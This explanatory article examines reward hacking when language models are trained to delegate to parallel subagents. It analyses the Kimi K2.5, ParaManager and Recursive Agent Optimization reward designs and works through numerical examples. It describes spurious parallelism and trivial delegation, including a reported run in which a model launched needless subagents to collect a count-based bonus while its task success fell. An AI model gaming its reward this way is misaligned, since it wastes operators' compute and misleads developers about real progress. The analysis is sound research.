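# Reward hacking when language models are trained to delegate to parallel subagents

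## How models learn to delegate and what gaming the reward looks like

A language model agent is a large language model that works on a task in steps. At each step, it writes some reasoning, calls a tool such as a web search or a code interpreter, and reads the result. An agent working alone takes these steps one after another, and everything it reads accumulates in its context window, the limited amount of text that the model can process at once. On long tasks, the agent becomes slow and its context window fills up. Several AI companies have therefore built systems in which one instance of a model, the orchestrator, splits the task, starts other instances that work at the same time, and combines what they return. Each of these other instances is a subagent, which does one piece of the task in its own context window.

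These teams can be large. The Chinese company Moonshot AI claims that Kimi K2.5, a model it released in early 2026, can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps, and that the model's successor can use up to 300 subagents. Zhang (2026) cites these figures in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, but treats them as company claims that nobody has independently reproduced.

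A developer can get a model to delegate by describing the subagent tool in the prompt. Delegating well is harder because the model has to choose parts of the task worth handing off, write usable instructions and combine the results. Some developers now teach this by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, a scoring rule gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The reward only approximates what the developers want, so a model can learn to raise it without doing more of the work.

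### How an episode runs

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final answer. The orchestrator delegates by issuing a command that spawns subagents, which are new model instances, each with a written brief. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) gave their model a Python interpreter with a function called launch_subagent. The model can start several subagents at once when their parts of the task are independent, or one after another when a later part needs an earlier result. Limits on the number of steps keep the episode from running forever.

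Each subagent then works in its own context. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which each subagent's brief contains a bounded objective, the relevant evidence so far and the constraints still open, so the subagent doesn't need the orchestrator's full history. The subagent returns a report with its findings, citations and remaining doubts, but not the raw record of its searches. The orchestrator waits for the reports, merges them, and either starts another round or answers.

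Much depends on how the orchestrator divides the task. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project to turn a body of mathematics into proofs that a computer can check. The orchestrator gives three to five subagents separate groups of files, merges their changes, and then rebuilds the whole project to check that it still works. The groups don't overlap because two subagents editing the same file produce conflicting edits, which take a lot of work to reconcile.

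Delegation can give a model more room for context and save time, but an episode may bring only one of these benefits. Gandhi and colleagues trained a small model on crafting puzzles, in which the player must make an item out of other items that also need making, and limited it to a context of 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model solved 24 percent of the puzzles alone and 95 percent with subagents. On the puzzles that both versions solved, the version with subagents took longer, 9.9 seconds compared with 7.1. Judging the subagents by time alone would have made them look harmful, even though they helped the model solve far more puzzles.

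### How training turns a score into behaviour

Most of the papers that Zhang surveyed use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and a checker or a second model scores each one. GRPO then compares each attempt with its group:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

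Suppose one attempt in four gets the right answer and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25, the correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, with a cap on how far one update can go. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, as *Range-GRPO* (2026) explains. If an orchestrator starts a useless subagent in an attempt that happens to succeed, the tokens that started the subagent also become more probable.

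The comparison also fails to help when all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail. Every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing about its task from that prompt, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. *RePO* (2025) finds this most evident on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard, and when the model's attempts have become very similar.

Researchers also differ on which agents to train. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report by Moonshot AI's Kimi Team, describes training only the orchestrator and keeping the subagents fixed. The team does this because the correctness of the final answer does not show how well each subagent worked. Any gaming in this setup has to come from the orchestrator's choices. Gandhi and colleagues and Wu and colleagues instead train the orchestrator and subagents together, as one model in two roles.

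The reward can have several parts. The outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer or product is right. An auxiliary reward is any extra term that developers add to steer behaviour, such as a bonus for starting subagents. Developers usually make the auxiliary reward small so that it cannot outweigh the outcome reward, but under GRPO a small bonus can still have a large effect. Suppose that all four attempts at a prompt are correct and one of them also collects a bonus of 0.1 for starting a subagent. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 1.1, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation gives the attempt with the bonus an advantage of about +1.73, the same as the only correct answer received in the earlier example. When the outcomes tie, the bonus alone decides the direction of training, and its small size does not weaken its effect. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by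 the standard deviation, so a small bonus has only a small effect.

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. In Zhang's example, developers reward successful tool calls, and models learn to make many redundant calls that succeed without advancing the task. Models can learn this without anything like an intention to cheat. Attempts with extra calls score higher, so training makes extra calls more frequent.

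### Why speed invites a reward for parallelism

Total work and the critical path are two ways to count the steps of an episode with subagents. Total work includes every step by every instance. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, and it sets the running time. Wu and colleagues compute it as the orchestrator's own steps plus the steps of the longest-running subagent in each batch. They count a command that starts a batch as one step, however many subagents it starts, and they don't count the writing of a subagent's final report. *Kimi K2.5* uses essentially the same quantity under the name "critical steps".

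A parallel batch takes as long as its longest branch. If two subagents split 16 steps of work into 14 and 2, the batch takes 14 steps; if they split it evenly, it takes 8. A third subagent shortens the batch only if it takes over part of the longest branch.

Even good delegation usually takes more work to save time. Gandhi and colleagues compared a model they trained to delegate with a single agent on the hardest crafting puzzles, this time without the tight context limit. On the puzzles that both solved, the delegating model averaged 694 steps and 73 seconds, while the single agent averaged 252 steps and 180 seconds.

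An outcome reward gives a correct answer the same score whether the critical path was 25 steps long or 10. A designer who wants speed therefore looks for another term to add to the reward, and the obvious candidate is the number of subagents or simultaneous calls. The software that runs the episodes can easily count these in every attempt, including failed ones, from the first day of training. The time saved by delegation is much harder to measure, since nobody knows how long the same model would have taken without it. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), for example, rewards parallelism directly, with one reward component that depends on whether the number of calls in a round reaches a threshold.

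Such a count measures how much the orchestrator has started, which can rise without anything finishing earlier. Wu and colleagues define speedup as total work divided by critical path, and this ratio has a similar weakness. Leaving aside the orchestrator's own steps, two parallel subagents of 8 steps each give a speedup of 16 ÷ 8 = 2. Adding a third 8-step subagent that repeats another's searches raises the speedup to 24 ÷ 8 = 3, but the answer arrives no sooner. Wu and colleagues warn that redundant subagents can inflate speedup in this way. They report it alongside answer quality, critical path and token use, and leave it out of the reward.

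### Serial collapse, spurious parallelism and trivial delegation

In serial collapse, the orchestrator settles into doing everything itself, one step after another. The Kimi Team coined the name and classed the behaviour as a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves the score, although a better strategy may exist. The mechanics of GRPO suggest how training gets there. An untrained orchestrator delegates badly because it writes vague briefs, its subagents return partial findings, and it merges them wrongly. Attempts with delegation then score below attempts without it, so training makes spawning rarer. Soon most groups contain no attempt with a subagent, so comparing attempts within those groups can't favour delegation, and the briefs and merging stop improving. Zhang describes a "zero-gradient region" in which the orchestrator has not yet learned to spawn.

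Serial collapse is not strictly a hack, because the orchestrator gets no extra reward for it and its answers may all be correct. But the developers lose the time and context space that subagents would have provided. A serial episode is not always a sign of collapse, since in some tasks each step depends on the one before. Gandhi and colleagues also trained their model on DeepDive, a set of research questions of that kind, where only 1.6 percent of its delegations ran concurrently, compared with 83.9 percent on the crafting puzzles.

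Spurious parallelism means starting many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task, which raises measured parallelism. This name also comes from the Kimi Team, and Zhang calls the same thing pseudo-parallelism. The subagents may do nothing, or several may run the same searches. Unlike serial collapse, it is a hack in the full sense, because the orchestrator receives a bonus that the developers meant for dividing up the work.

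Trivial delegation means giving subagents subtasks that are easy to complete but contribute nothing. It raises the reward when the reward includes a term for successful subtasks, because subagents rarely fail at easy ones. Gandhi and colleagues saw this in a training run whose bonus grew with the number of successful subagents. The model learned to launch many subagents on what they call "easy but unnecessary sub-tasks".

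The two hacks can occur in one episode, since spawning many trivial subagents also raises the subagent count, but they are worth distinguishing because they are detected differently. Trivial delegation is visible in the brief. Subagents that duplicate one another may each do long and competent work, so someone who read only one of their reports would find nothing wrong with it.

### Four episodes for one task

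The made-up example below compares the step counts of these behaviours. The task is to find the founding years of 24 companies. Each company takes one lookup step, no lookup depends on another, and writing the final answer takes one more step. All four episodes end in the same correct answer.

In the serial episode, A, the orchestrator looks up all 24 companies itself and answers. In the balanced episode, B, it uses one step to start 3 subagents, gives each 8 different companies, waits for the reports and answers.

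In episode C, the orchestrator starts 12 subagents that do 8 lookups each. Three of them together cover the 24 companies, exactly as in episode B, and the other nine repeat lookups those three are already doing.

In episode D, the decoy, the orchestrator also starts 12 subagents, but gives each a trivial one-step task, such as checking the spelling of a company's name. All 12 succeed. The orchestrator then does the 24 lookups itself and answers.

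| Episode | Subagents | Critical path | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, serial | 0 | 24 + 1 = 25 | 24 + 1 = 25 |
| B, balanced | 3 | 1 + 8 + 1 = 10 | 1 + (3 × 8) + 1 = 26 |
| C, duplicated | 12 | 1 + 8 + 1 = 10 | 1 + (12 × 8) + 1 = 98 |
| D, decoy | 12 | 1 + 1 + 24 + 1 = 27 | 1 + (12 × 1) + 24 + 1 = 38 |

Episode B does one more step of work than episode A and finishes in less than half the time. Episode C does almost four times as much work as B and finishes no sooner. Episode D starts as many subagents as C and takes two steps longer than an instance working alone.

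## Rewarding the act of spawning subagents

The simplest remedy for serial collapse is to reward the orchestrator for starting subagents. Moonshot AI used such a bonus to train Kimi K2.5 and phased it out during training. ParaManager, a smaller system, had a capped bonus that apparently stayed in place throughout training.

### The case for a bonus

A model can't learn that delegating helps if it never delegates. Suppose an untrained orchestrator starts subagents in 2 percent of its attempts, and the trainer compares attempts at the same prompt in groups of eight. Only about 15 percent of the groups then contain any attempts that use a subagent. If the orchestrator solves 60 percent of its tasks alone but only 40 percent when it delegates, training makes spawning rarer. Once it spawns in 0.5 percent of attempts, only about 4 percent of groups contain a subagent. The orchestrator might have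 learned to solve 80 percent of the tasks by delegating, but it no longer gets the practice.

If a correct answer earns 1 and any use of subagents earns a bonus of 0.3, a delegated attempt earns 0.7 on average and a serial one earns 0.6. The orchestrator then spawns subagents more often even though it is still bad at delegating, and its briefs can improve with practice. Once delegated attempts succeed more than 60 percent of the time, the outcome reward alone favours them and the trainer can withdraw the bonus.

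The same numbers show how a bonus can go wrong. On a task where even skilled delegation succeeds only half the time, any bonus above 0.1 trains the orchestrator to delegate even though it then does worse. On a task that both methods solve equally often, delegation is only faster, and the outcome reward doesn't count speed, so nothing sustains delegation after the bonus ends. A designer who rewards spawning therefore has to decide when to end the bonus and how to sustain useful delegation afterwards.

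### The Kimi K2.5 reward

The technical report *Kimi K2.5*, from February 2026, describes a method called Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). An attempt y at a task x earns

r_PARL(x, y) = λ1 · r_parallel + λ2 · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

The last term, r_perf, is the outcome reward, which scores the success and quality of the solution. The other two terms are auxiliary rewards, weighted by λ1 and λ2.

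The Kimi Team added r_parallel, which it labels an "instantiation reward", to prevent serial collapse by rewarding the orchestrator for creating subagents. This reward encourages spurious parallelism, a reward hack that the team names and guards against with r_finish, which rewards subtasks that subagents complete successfully. The guard is imperfect because subagents can also complete trivial subtasks.

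The team anneals λ1 and λ2 to zero during training. Moonshot's launch post for *Kimi K2.5* calls this "staged reward shaping", which encourages parallelism early and gradually shifts the emphasis to task success. By the end, only r_perf remains, so an idle subagent earns no reward. This does not guarantee that the orchestrator will drop a habit it learned earlier.

Annealing the spawning bonus weakens its effect gradually because Moonshot's method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does both. If one of four correct attempts collects a bonus, cutting the bonus from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts that attempt's advantage from 0.075 to 0.0075. Under GRPO the advantage would stay the same, so when outcomes tie, slowly lowering the bonus's weight barely weakens its effect until the weight is almost exactly zero.

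The team applied this reward only to the orchestrator. To save computation, they trained the orchestrator with small frozen subagents first, then with larger ones.

### The limit on critical steps

The second part of the design is a limit on the length of an episode. The Kimi Team divides an episode into T stages. In each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents that run in parallel. The team then computes

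CriticalSteps = Σ over stages t = 1 … T of ( S_main(t) + max over i of S_sub,i(t) )

Here S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,i(t) is the number subagent i takes in that stage. For the balanced episode in the 24-company example, the formula gives (1 + 8) + 1 = 10.

The reward formula does not include critical steps. The team uses them to constrain episodes, and its launch post describes the constraint as a bottleneck that makes sequential execution impractical. Under a hypothetical limit of 20 critical steps, the balanced episode would finish, but the serial one, which needs 25, would run out of steps before the orchestrator could answer and so would fail. The outcome reward itself would then favour delegation, and the limit can continue to have this effect after λ1 and λ2 reach zero.

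A limit on total steps would have the opposite effect, because the balanced episode takes one more total step than the serial one. Limiting critical steps instead makes delegation attractive, but it doesn't penalize duplicated work. Twelve subagents that repeat one another's lookups also finish in 10 critical steps. As the Kimi Team points out, spawning extra subagents yields little benefit unless it shortens the longest branch, but under this measure the extra subagents carry no penalty either.

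The team doesn't give the limits it used in training, but it does give the limits for its evaluations. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web research questions, the orchestrator may take 15 steps and each subagent may take 100. The orchestrator has little choice but to delegate, because it would otherwise have only 15 tool calls to answer a question. On WideSearch, a benchmark of broad information gathering, the orchestrator may take 100 steps, the same as each subagent.

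### Prompts that favour parallel work

The team also wrote synthetic training prompts that are hard for one agent to finish within fixed budgets of reasoning steps and tool calls. Some require wide search across many independent sources, and others require deep search, with several lines of reasoning that the orchestrator can combine only late in the episode. The team added tasks modelled on real work, such as analysing long documents and downloading large numbers of files. None of the prompts includes an instruction to work in parallel.

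Leaving out the instruction makes sense if the orchestrator is meant to decide for itself when to delegate. If every training prompt asked for parallel work, the model could learn to delegate when asked without learning to recognise tasks that divide well. With these prompts, the orchestrator has to find the division itself, and r_perf rewards it for doing so because a serial attempt tends to run out of steps.

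It is hard to tell what the spawning bonus contributed, because the step limit and the choice of tasks also encourage delegation. Both can stay in place after the bonus is annealed. An orchestrator that still delegates at the end of training may have needed the bonus to get started, or the tasks and the limit may have been enough without it.

Training only on tasks that divide well also gives an orchestrator little practice at working alone. The Kimi Team writes that it doesn't assume parallelism is an advantage and that the orchestrator learns whether to use it. Yet its three swarm benchmarks consist of web research, broad information gathering, and bulk jobs such as reading more than 100 documents or writing texts of over 100,000 words. None of them consists of small tasks best done without subagents.

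In the evaluation, the description of the tool that the orchestrator uses to assign work to subagents includes the advice to "launch multiple agents concurrently whenever possible". The amount of delegation in the results therefore reflects this advice as well as the training.

### What the Kimi results test

On WideSearch, the swarm raised item-level F1 from 72.8 to 79.0 percent (the results table lists the starting figure as 72.7). Item-level F1 combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of required items that the model found. On Moonshot's own swarm benchmark, the score rose from 41.6 to 58.3.

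The largest gain was on BrowseComp, from 60.6 to 78.4, but most of it may have little to do with parallel work. A single agent that discards its history whenever its context window fills up scored 74.9, gaining 14.3 of the 17.8 points without subagents. The BrowseComp scores also come from single runs, while the WideSearch scores are averages of four runs.

Moonshot also reports that the swarm is faster than a single agent. On WideSearch, the swarm reached an F1 score of 30 percent 3 times faster and a score of 70 percent 4.5 times faster. The single agent's time grew about fourfold between those targets, while the swarm's stayed low. The technical report calls this quantity execution time, but the launch post describes the 3 to 4.5 times saving as a reduction in critical steps, which it says translates into a saving of up to 4.5 times in wall-clock time. Steps can vary in length, since one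 may be a quick search and another a long download, so the figure is more reliable as an approximate saving than as an exact timing.

All these comparisons are between a complete system with subagents and a single agent. They show that the whole design works well on tasks of this kind, but they don't test the guards against reward hacking. The Kimi Team reports no run without r_finish, no run that kept the spawning bonus until the end, and no run that relied only on the prompts and step limit. It also gives no count of spurious subagents before or after it added the guard. The team says r_finish prevents spurious parallelism, which explains why it included the term, but it reports no measurement of whether the term works.

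The team publishes a training curve in which accuracy and average parallelism rise together. This is mildly reassuring, since falling accuracy alongside rising parallelism would have been a warning sign. But spurious parallelism would also increase the number of parallel subagents. The curve would be more informative if it also showed λ1 and λ2, because parallelism that kept rising while the bonus for spawning subagents disappeared would suggest that delegation had begun to increase reward without the bonus.

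### What Moonshot leaves out

The Kimi Team publishes the three-part sum but not the formulas for r_parallel and r_finish, and different versions of r_parallel would create different incentives. If each subagent adds the same amount to the term, only the finish term and the limits on the episode keep the number of subagents down. If the term is a fixed amount for any delegation at all, a second subagent adds nothing to it, so the orchestrator has little reason to inflate the count. A term that rewards the share of work done in parallel would create a third set of incentives. The team also doesn't give the starting values of λ1 and λ2, or say when and how quickly they fall. Without these details and the formulas, another laboratory could copy the general idea but not the exact reward.

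Moonshot's material on the next model, K2.6, does not settle these points. A help page, Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, lists three rewards: the quality of the final result, "true parallelism achieved" and the completion rate of subtasks. It warns of "fake parallelism", or meaningless subtasks that game the metrics. It describes serial collapse as an orchestrator handing everything to one subagent, whereas the K2.5 report uses the term for an orchestrator that works alone. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* attributes K2.6's ability to run a swarm to the same PARL method, but Moonshot has not disclosed how K2.6's training differs from K2.5's.

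NVIDIA lists the newer K2.6 at 83.2 percent on BrowseComp as a single agent and 86.3 percent with the swarm. This 3.1-point difference is close to the 3.5 points that separated the K2.5 swarm from a single agent with the discard rule. It supports the suspicion that parallel work accounted for only a small part of the original 17.8-point gain in accuracy, though these scores don't measure speed.

### Paying for spawning or for speed

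Zhang's survey, published in May 2026, uses the Kimi reward as its main example but describes r_parallel as rewarding "genuine speedup over a serial baseline" rather than instantiation. The decoy episode, with its twelve spell-checking subagents, would earn a reward for instantiation but none for genuine speedup, because it takes longer than working alone.

The phrase "true parallelism" on the K2.6 help page is closer to Zhang's reading, but the technical report is the better authority on how the model was trained, and it uses the phrase "incentivizing subagent instantiation". The design of the reward also suggests that r_parallel rewards spawning subagents. If it rewarded only real time savings, idle subagents would never earn it, and the team would have had little need to add r_finish to guard against them. Until Moonshot publishes the formula, the report's label is the safer guide.

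Zhang places r_parallel in a family of orchestration rewards, which are based on properties of the whole system, such as speedup or the share of subagents that finish. The survey treats such rewards as temporary scaffolds that help early in training, when the orchestrator has not yet learned to spawn subagents. Once it has learned, they become harmful, because it can collect them by spawning too many subagents or padding the parallel work. A bonus large enough to get a reluctant orchestrator to spawn may also be large enough to make a competent one overdo it. Zhang regards the annealing in K2.5 as the clearest public acknowledgement of this problem. The Kimi Team published no run with a permanent bonus, so the claim that it would have done harm is sensible but has not been tested directly.

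Zhang warns that an orchestrator can go back to never spawning subagents as the auxiliary rewards decay, and recommends lowering them in stages rather than abruptly. A trainer can remove the bonus too quickly or too slowly, and nobody has a theory of the right schedule. Zhang would like the reward weights to depend on a measurable sign that the orchestrator has learned, rather than on the number of training steps, but found no such method in a collection of 84 works. In the works that combine several rewards, researchers set the weights by hand.

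Trainers already have several attempts at each prompt, so they could lower the bonus once attempts that use subagents succeed more often than serial ones. This comparison would need prompts whose attempts include both kinds, which are scarce at the start of training, when the bonus matters most. It would also miss tasks on which delegation saves time without changing the success rate.

A deeper problem is that an orchestrator that succeeds after spawning a subagent might also have succeeded alone. Zhang argues that no reward based only on what happened in the attempt can settle whether it would have. Sometimes an orchestrator does well to spawn nothing, but a bonus for spawning doesn't reward that decision, and Zhang found no method that does.

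Zhang mentions two other ways to decide when to spawn subagents. AgentSpawn uses a learned estimate of a task's complexity, and HALO runs a tree search over possible spawning decisions. Neither measures what would have happened without the subagent, so both replace the bonus with another approximation.

### ParaManager's capped bonus

ParaManager, which *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* introduced in April 2026, pays for parallelism with a formula that anyone can inspect. Its orchestrator is a model with 4 billion parameters that sends subtasks to agents running on three larger models, and can also use tools such as a Python interpreter. It works in rounds, with at most 12 rounds per task and four calls per round. The reward for an attempt is a plain sum:

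R = R_task + R_fmt + R_div + R_eff

R_task is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. R_fmt is the share of rounds in which the orchestrator follows the required output format. R_div, the diversity reward, contains the bonus for parallelism:

R_div = ½ (R_par + R_tool)

R_par = 1 if (1/T) · Σ n_t ≥ 1.25, otherwise 0

R_tool = 1 if the attempt uses at least 3 different tools, otherwise 0

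In these formulas, T is the number of rounds and n_t is the number of calls in round t. The breadth term R_par is binary, so over four rounds an orchestrator earns it with five calls and gets no more for making sixteen. A call to a Python interpreter counts the same as a call to an agent, so the term measures parallel calls of any kind.

The cap matters because the developers used GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If all eight attempts at a prompt pass the threshold, they receive the same breadth bonus, and the subtraction cancels it. The bonus then has no effect until some attempt falls back below the threshold. A bonus that grows with the number of calls would keep favoring more calls as long as some attempts made more than others. ParaManager's bonus fades in this limited sense without an annealing schedule, although it still penalizes an orchestrator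 that goes back to single calls.

The efficiency reward pulls in the other direction. It averages a score for the length of the attempt and a score for the cost of its tool calls:

R_eff = ½ (R_len + R_cost)

R_cost = 1 if C ≤ 8, otherwise max(0, (16 − C) ÷ 8)

C is a weighted count of the calls. Most agent calls count as one, a call to an agent that samples four solutions counts as four, and a direct call to Python or the search tool counts as zero. R_len works the same way, with a target of 12,288 tokens and a score of zero at twice that length.

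Under the efficiency term, an extra one-unit call above the budget lowers R by 1/16, before counting the tokens it adds, but passing the breadth threshold raises R by 1/2. An orchestrator just below the threshold therefore gains by adding a useless call. Beyond the threshold, more useless calls earn nothing and may lower R, which discourages the orchestrator from adding subagents indefinitely.

The size of the diversity reward is more worrying. It can reach 1, the same as the reward for a correct answer, so a wrong answer that passes both diversity thresholds ties with a correct answer that passes neither if their format and efficiency scores are equal. Kimi K2.5's training ends with the outcome reward alone, but ParaManager's formula doesn't give a correct answer more weight than how the model worked.

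### What the ParaManager experiments show

When the developers removed the diversity reward, accuracy rose less steadily, stopped improving early, and settled at a lower level. The average number of different tools per attempt also dropped quickly and then stayed flat. This is better evidence than the Kimi Team offers for its bonus, since only one part of the reward changed. But the experiment removed R_par and R_tool together, so it cannot show whether rewarding parallel calls helped or whether the gain came entirely from the variety of tools.

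The developers also claim that the diversity reward does not lead to redundant calls, because the efficiency reward restrains them, but they report no count of redundant calls. The closest evidence is a test of different cost budgets on mathematics problems. Raising the budget from 8 to 16 units increased token use by 13 percent and accuracy by only 0.84 points, while cutting it to 4 lowered accuracy by 3.14 points. Calls within the standard budget seem useful on average, and calls beyond it add little.

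When the developers forced ParaManager to make its calls one after another, average accuracy across eight benchmarks fell from 70.48 to 66.48 percent. On the mathematics problems, the parallel version used about 18 percent more tokens than the serial one and finished 20 percent sooner. The developers attribute the gain in accuracy to cross-checking. In one of their examples, a coding agent answered a counting problem with 21, and an agent that samples several solutions answered 45. The orchestrator asked a reviewer to examine the conflict. The reviewer found that the code had wrongly excluded numbers with leading zeros, and that the correct answer was 45. In a search task, giving two agents the same question would look like duplication, but here their conflicting answers led the reviewer to the error.

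The developers describe no schedule for lowering any reward term, so the bonus apparently stays on throughout training. Training lasted only 50 reinforcement learning steps, which gave the orchestrator less time to find exploits than a long run would. The trained model spread its calls fairly evenly over four tools, while the untrained model had relied mainly on one. The developers interpret this as a sign that the orchestrator chooses tools to suit each subtask, but a reward for using at least three tools could produce the same pattern.

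Before reinforcement learning, the developers trained the orchestrator on 4,470 successful examples of delegation, including some in which it recovered from failed calls. When they skipped this stage, the model rarely produced executable calls and drifted into answering directly without tools. They mention no change to the reward for that run, which suggests that the breadth bonus was active and did not prevent the drift. A bonus can reinforce occasional attempts at delegation, but only if the orchestrator can already make valid calls.

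## Rewarding the success of delegated subtasks

An orchestrator can collect a spawning bonus even if its subagents achieve nothing. Trainers can instead make the bonus depend on whether the subagents complete their subtasks, as Moonshot's finish term does. Gandhi and colleagues found that their model learned to game this kind of reward when it was based on the number of successful subagents, but not when it was based on the share that succeeded.

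### How each instance earns its reward

In Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO), a model instance can start copies of itself, which can start more copies, so an attempt can grow into a tree. The root is the instance that receives the original task. An instance's children are the copies it starts, and an instance with no children is a leaf.

Every instance in the tree has its own reward. For an instance X with n children,

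R(X) = s(X) + λ · (1/n) · Σ s(c), summed over the children c

Here s(X) is a score from 0 to 1 for how well X did the task it received. The rest of the formula is the delegation bonus, the average score of X's children multiplied by a weight λ. An instance with no children gets no bonus. With λ = 0.4, a root that solves its task and has three of its four children succeed earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. The same formula gives each child's reward.

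The model invents the subtasks itself, so trainers need some way to score them. Gandhi and colleagues allow the score to come from a program that checks the result, a second language model acting as judge, or, if neither is available, the success of the root. With the last option, the bonus mostly stops measuring whether the subtasks succeeded, because every child gets the same score as the root. Any correct attempt with at least one subagent then earns 1.4, whatever the subagent did.

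They recommend a bonus only when the untrained model delegates too rarely to learn from it. They set λ to 0 for their main crafting runs and for the DeepDive research questions, because the model already delegated sometimes. They set it to 0.4 for Oolong-Real, whose questions are about Dungeons & Dragons game transcripts that are too long for the model's 32,000-token training context. They call this use of the bonus a warm start but don't describe reducing λ during training.

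RAO trains on each instance's reward minus the average root reward of the other attempts at the same task. Like Moonshot's method, it doesn't divide this difference by the standard deviation.

### The crafting task

Gandhi and colleagues ran the comparison on TextCraft-Synth, the crafting puzzles they had used to test delegation under a tight context limit. A program generates the items and recipes, so the researchers can make the puzzles as deep as they like. Easy puzzles have 2 to 3 layers of crafting, medium ones 4 to 6 and hard ones 7 to 9. The researchers trained only on medium puzzles.

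The model can look up recipes, view its inventory, craft an item, or launch a subagent with a list of items to make and a budget of steps. All instances share one inventory, so a parent can immediately use whatever its subagent has made.

This setting is good for testing subtask rewards because a program can check exactly whether a subagent made the items on its list, though it doesn't check whether the parent needed them. Easy subtasks are also simple to find because the recipe lookup shows how many layers of crafting each item requires. An item with a depth of 1 takes one crafting step from base ingredients, and a subagent will rarely fail to make it.

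### A count against a rate

For the comparison, Gandhi and colleagues set λ to 0.4 and trained for 50 steps. One version of the reward used the formula above, with the children's success rate. The other used the number of successful children, which amounts to leaving out the division by n:

R(X) = s(X) + λ · Σ s(c)

When rewarded for the count, the model learned to launch many subagents on easy subtasks that the puzzle didn't require. The number of subagents and the time per training step kept rising, and after about step 40, success on the puzzles fell. The model did not develop this behavior when rewarded for the rate.

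The hack appeared quickly. Gandhi and colleagues used batches of 16 tasks with eight attempts at each, so 50 steps amount to about 6,400 attempts. Keeping a training run short doesn't prevent hacking when the reward keeps growing with the number of subagents.

The useless subagents used extra computing time and slowed training, but it matters more that the model became worse at the task. Gandhi and colleagues report no repeat runs with other random seeds, so the exact step at which success began to fall could be due to chance. The growth in the number of subagents is less likely to be due to chance because it follows from the formula.

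Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues had predicted this in May 2026, when they explained on the project page for *Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO)* that a rate avoids rewarding the agent for spawning children purely to collect the bonus. They added the experiment in a later version of the paper.

### Why the count keeps growing

The table applies both formulas to four hypothetical attempts at one puzzle, with λ at 0.4. It assumes that every child succeeds.

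| Attempt | Reward with a count | Reward with a rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no subagents | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct, 3 useful subagents | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Correct, 3 useful and 9 needless subagents | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Wrong, 12 needless subagents | 4.8 | 0.4 |

When the reward counts successful children, each additional child that succeeds with probability p adds 0.4 × p to the expected reward. This is never negative, and it is almost 0.4 for an easy subtask, so three easy subtasks add more than the 1 point that the root earns for solving the puzzle. A failed attempt that launches 12 needless subagents on easy subtasks therefore earns more than twice as much as a correct attempt with 3 useful ones, and training favours the failed attempt.

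Launching extra subagents has almost no downside for the parent, because the reward has no term for tokens, steps or time. The parent writes its commands as Python code, so one block can launch ten subagents as easily as one, and each child uses its own step budget. The extra subagents do take more computing power from the people running the training, whose computers must generate all the extra text before the model can learn from it.

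Needless subagents can still harm the answer in TextCraft-Synth because they take ingredients from the shared inventory. The puzzle guarantees enough ingredients for the target, but a subagent making something else may use up what the target needs. This could be part of why success fell after step 40, though Gandhi and colleagues don't test it. Under the count, the model could fail the puzzle this way and still earn more reward overall.

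Comparing attempts with one another keeps pushing up the number of children they launch. Suppose all eight attempts at a puzzle are correct, and seven launch two successful children while one launches five. The seven each earn a reward of 1.8 and the other earns 3.0, which gives it an advantage of 1.2. Once training has made five children typical, an attempt with eight earns 4.2 against 3.0 and again has an advantage of 1.2, so the incentive to add three more children is as strong as before.

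Recursion multiplies the effect, since every instance receives its own bonus by the same formula. In their main crafting runs, Gandhi and colleagues limited the tree to six levels below the root during training. If every instance above the last level starts two children, the tree contains 126 subagents, and if each starts three, it contains 1,092. Slightly more children per instance can therefore make training steps much slower.

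Developers can also limit the tree of subagents directly. Infini-AI-Lab's *TextCraft (Recursive Agent)*, a training recipe based on RAO, allows three levels of recursion, four children per instance and eight subagents running at once. The first two limits allow at most 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 subagents in the tree. The recipe also sets its cap on the delegation reward to zero, so the model can't earn a bonus for delegating. Limiting the tree reduces the harm a bad incentive can do but doesn't remove the incentive. If the reward included a bonus based on the number of subagents, the model could still earn more by launching all 84.

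The rate removes the reason to add more. Suppose an instance has n children and a share r of them succeed. Another child, with probability p of succeeding, changes the expected rate by

(p − r) ÷ (n + 1)

If all the children already succeed, r is 1 and no additional child can raise it, however easy its task. If the new child is less likely to succeed than the others, the expected rate falls. In the example with eight correct attempts, all eight earn 1.4, so the attempt with five children has no advantage. The bonus never exceeds 0.4, and a failed attempt can't earn more than a correct one. A child with an easy task can still raise the average when other children fail, but the gain shrinks as n grows.

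### Rewards for the subagents' own work

Apart from the delegation bonus, RAO rewards each subagent for its own success. Gandhi and colleagues call these rewards dense, and in another experiment they compared them with sparse rewards, where every subagent received the root's reward. After 100 training steps on medium crafting puzzles, success reached 0.89 with dense rewards and 0.79 with sparse ones.

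The sparse reward gives full credit to a useless subagent in a successful attempt and none to a subagent that did its work well in a failed attempt. Dense rewards correct this, but a model might be able to increase its reward by giving itself easy subtasks.

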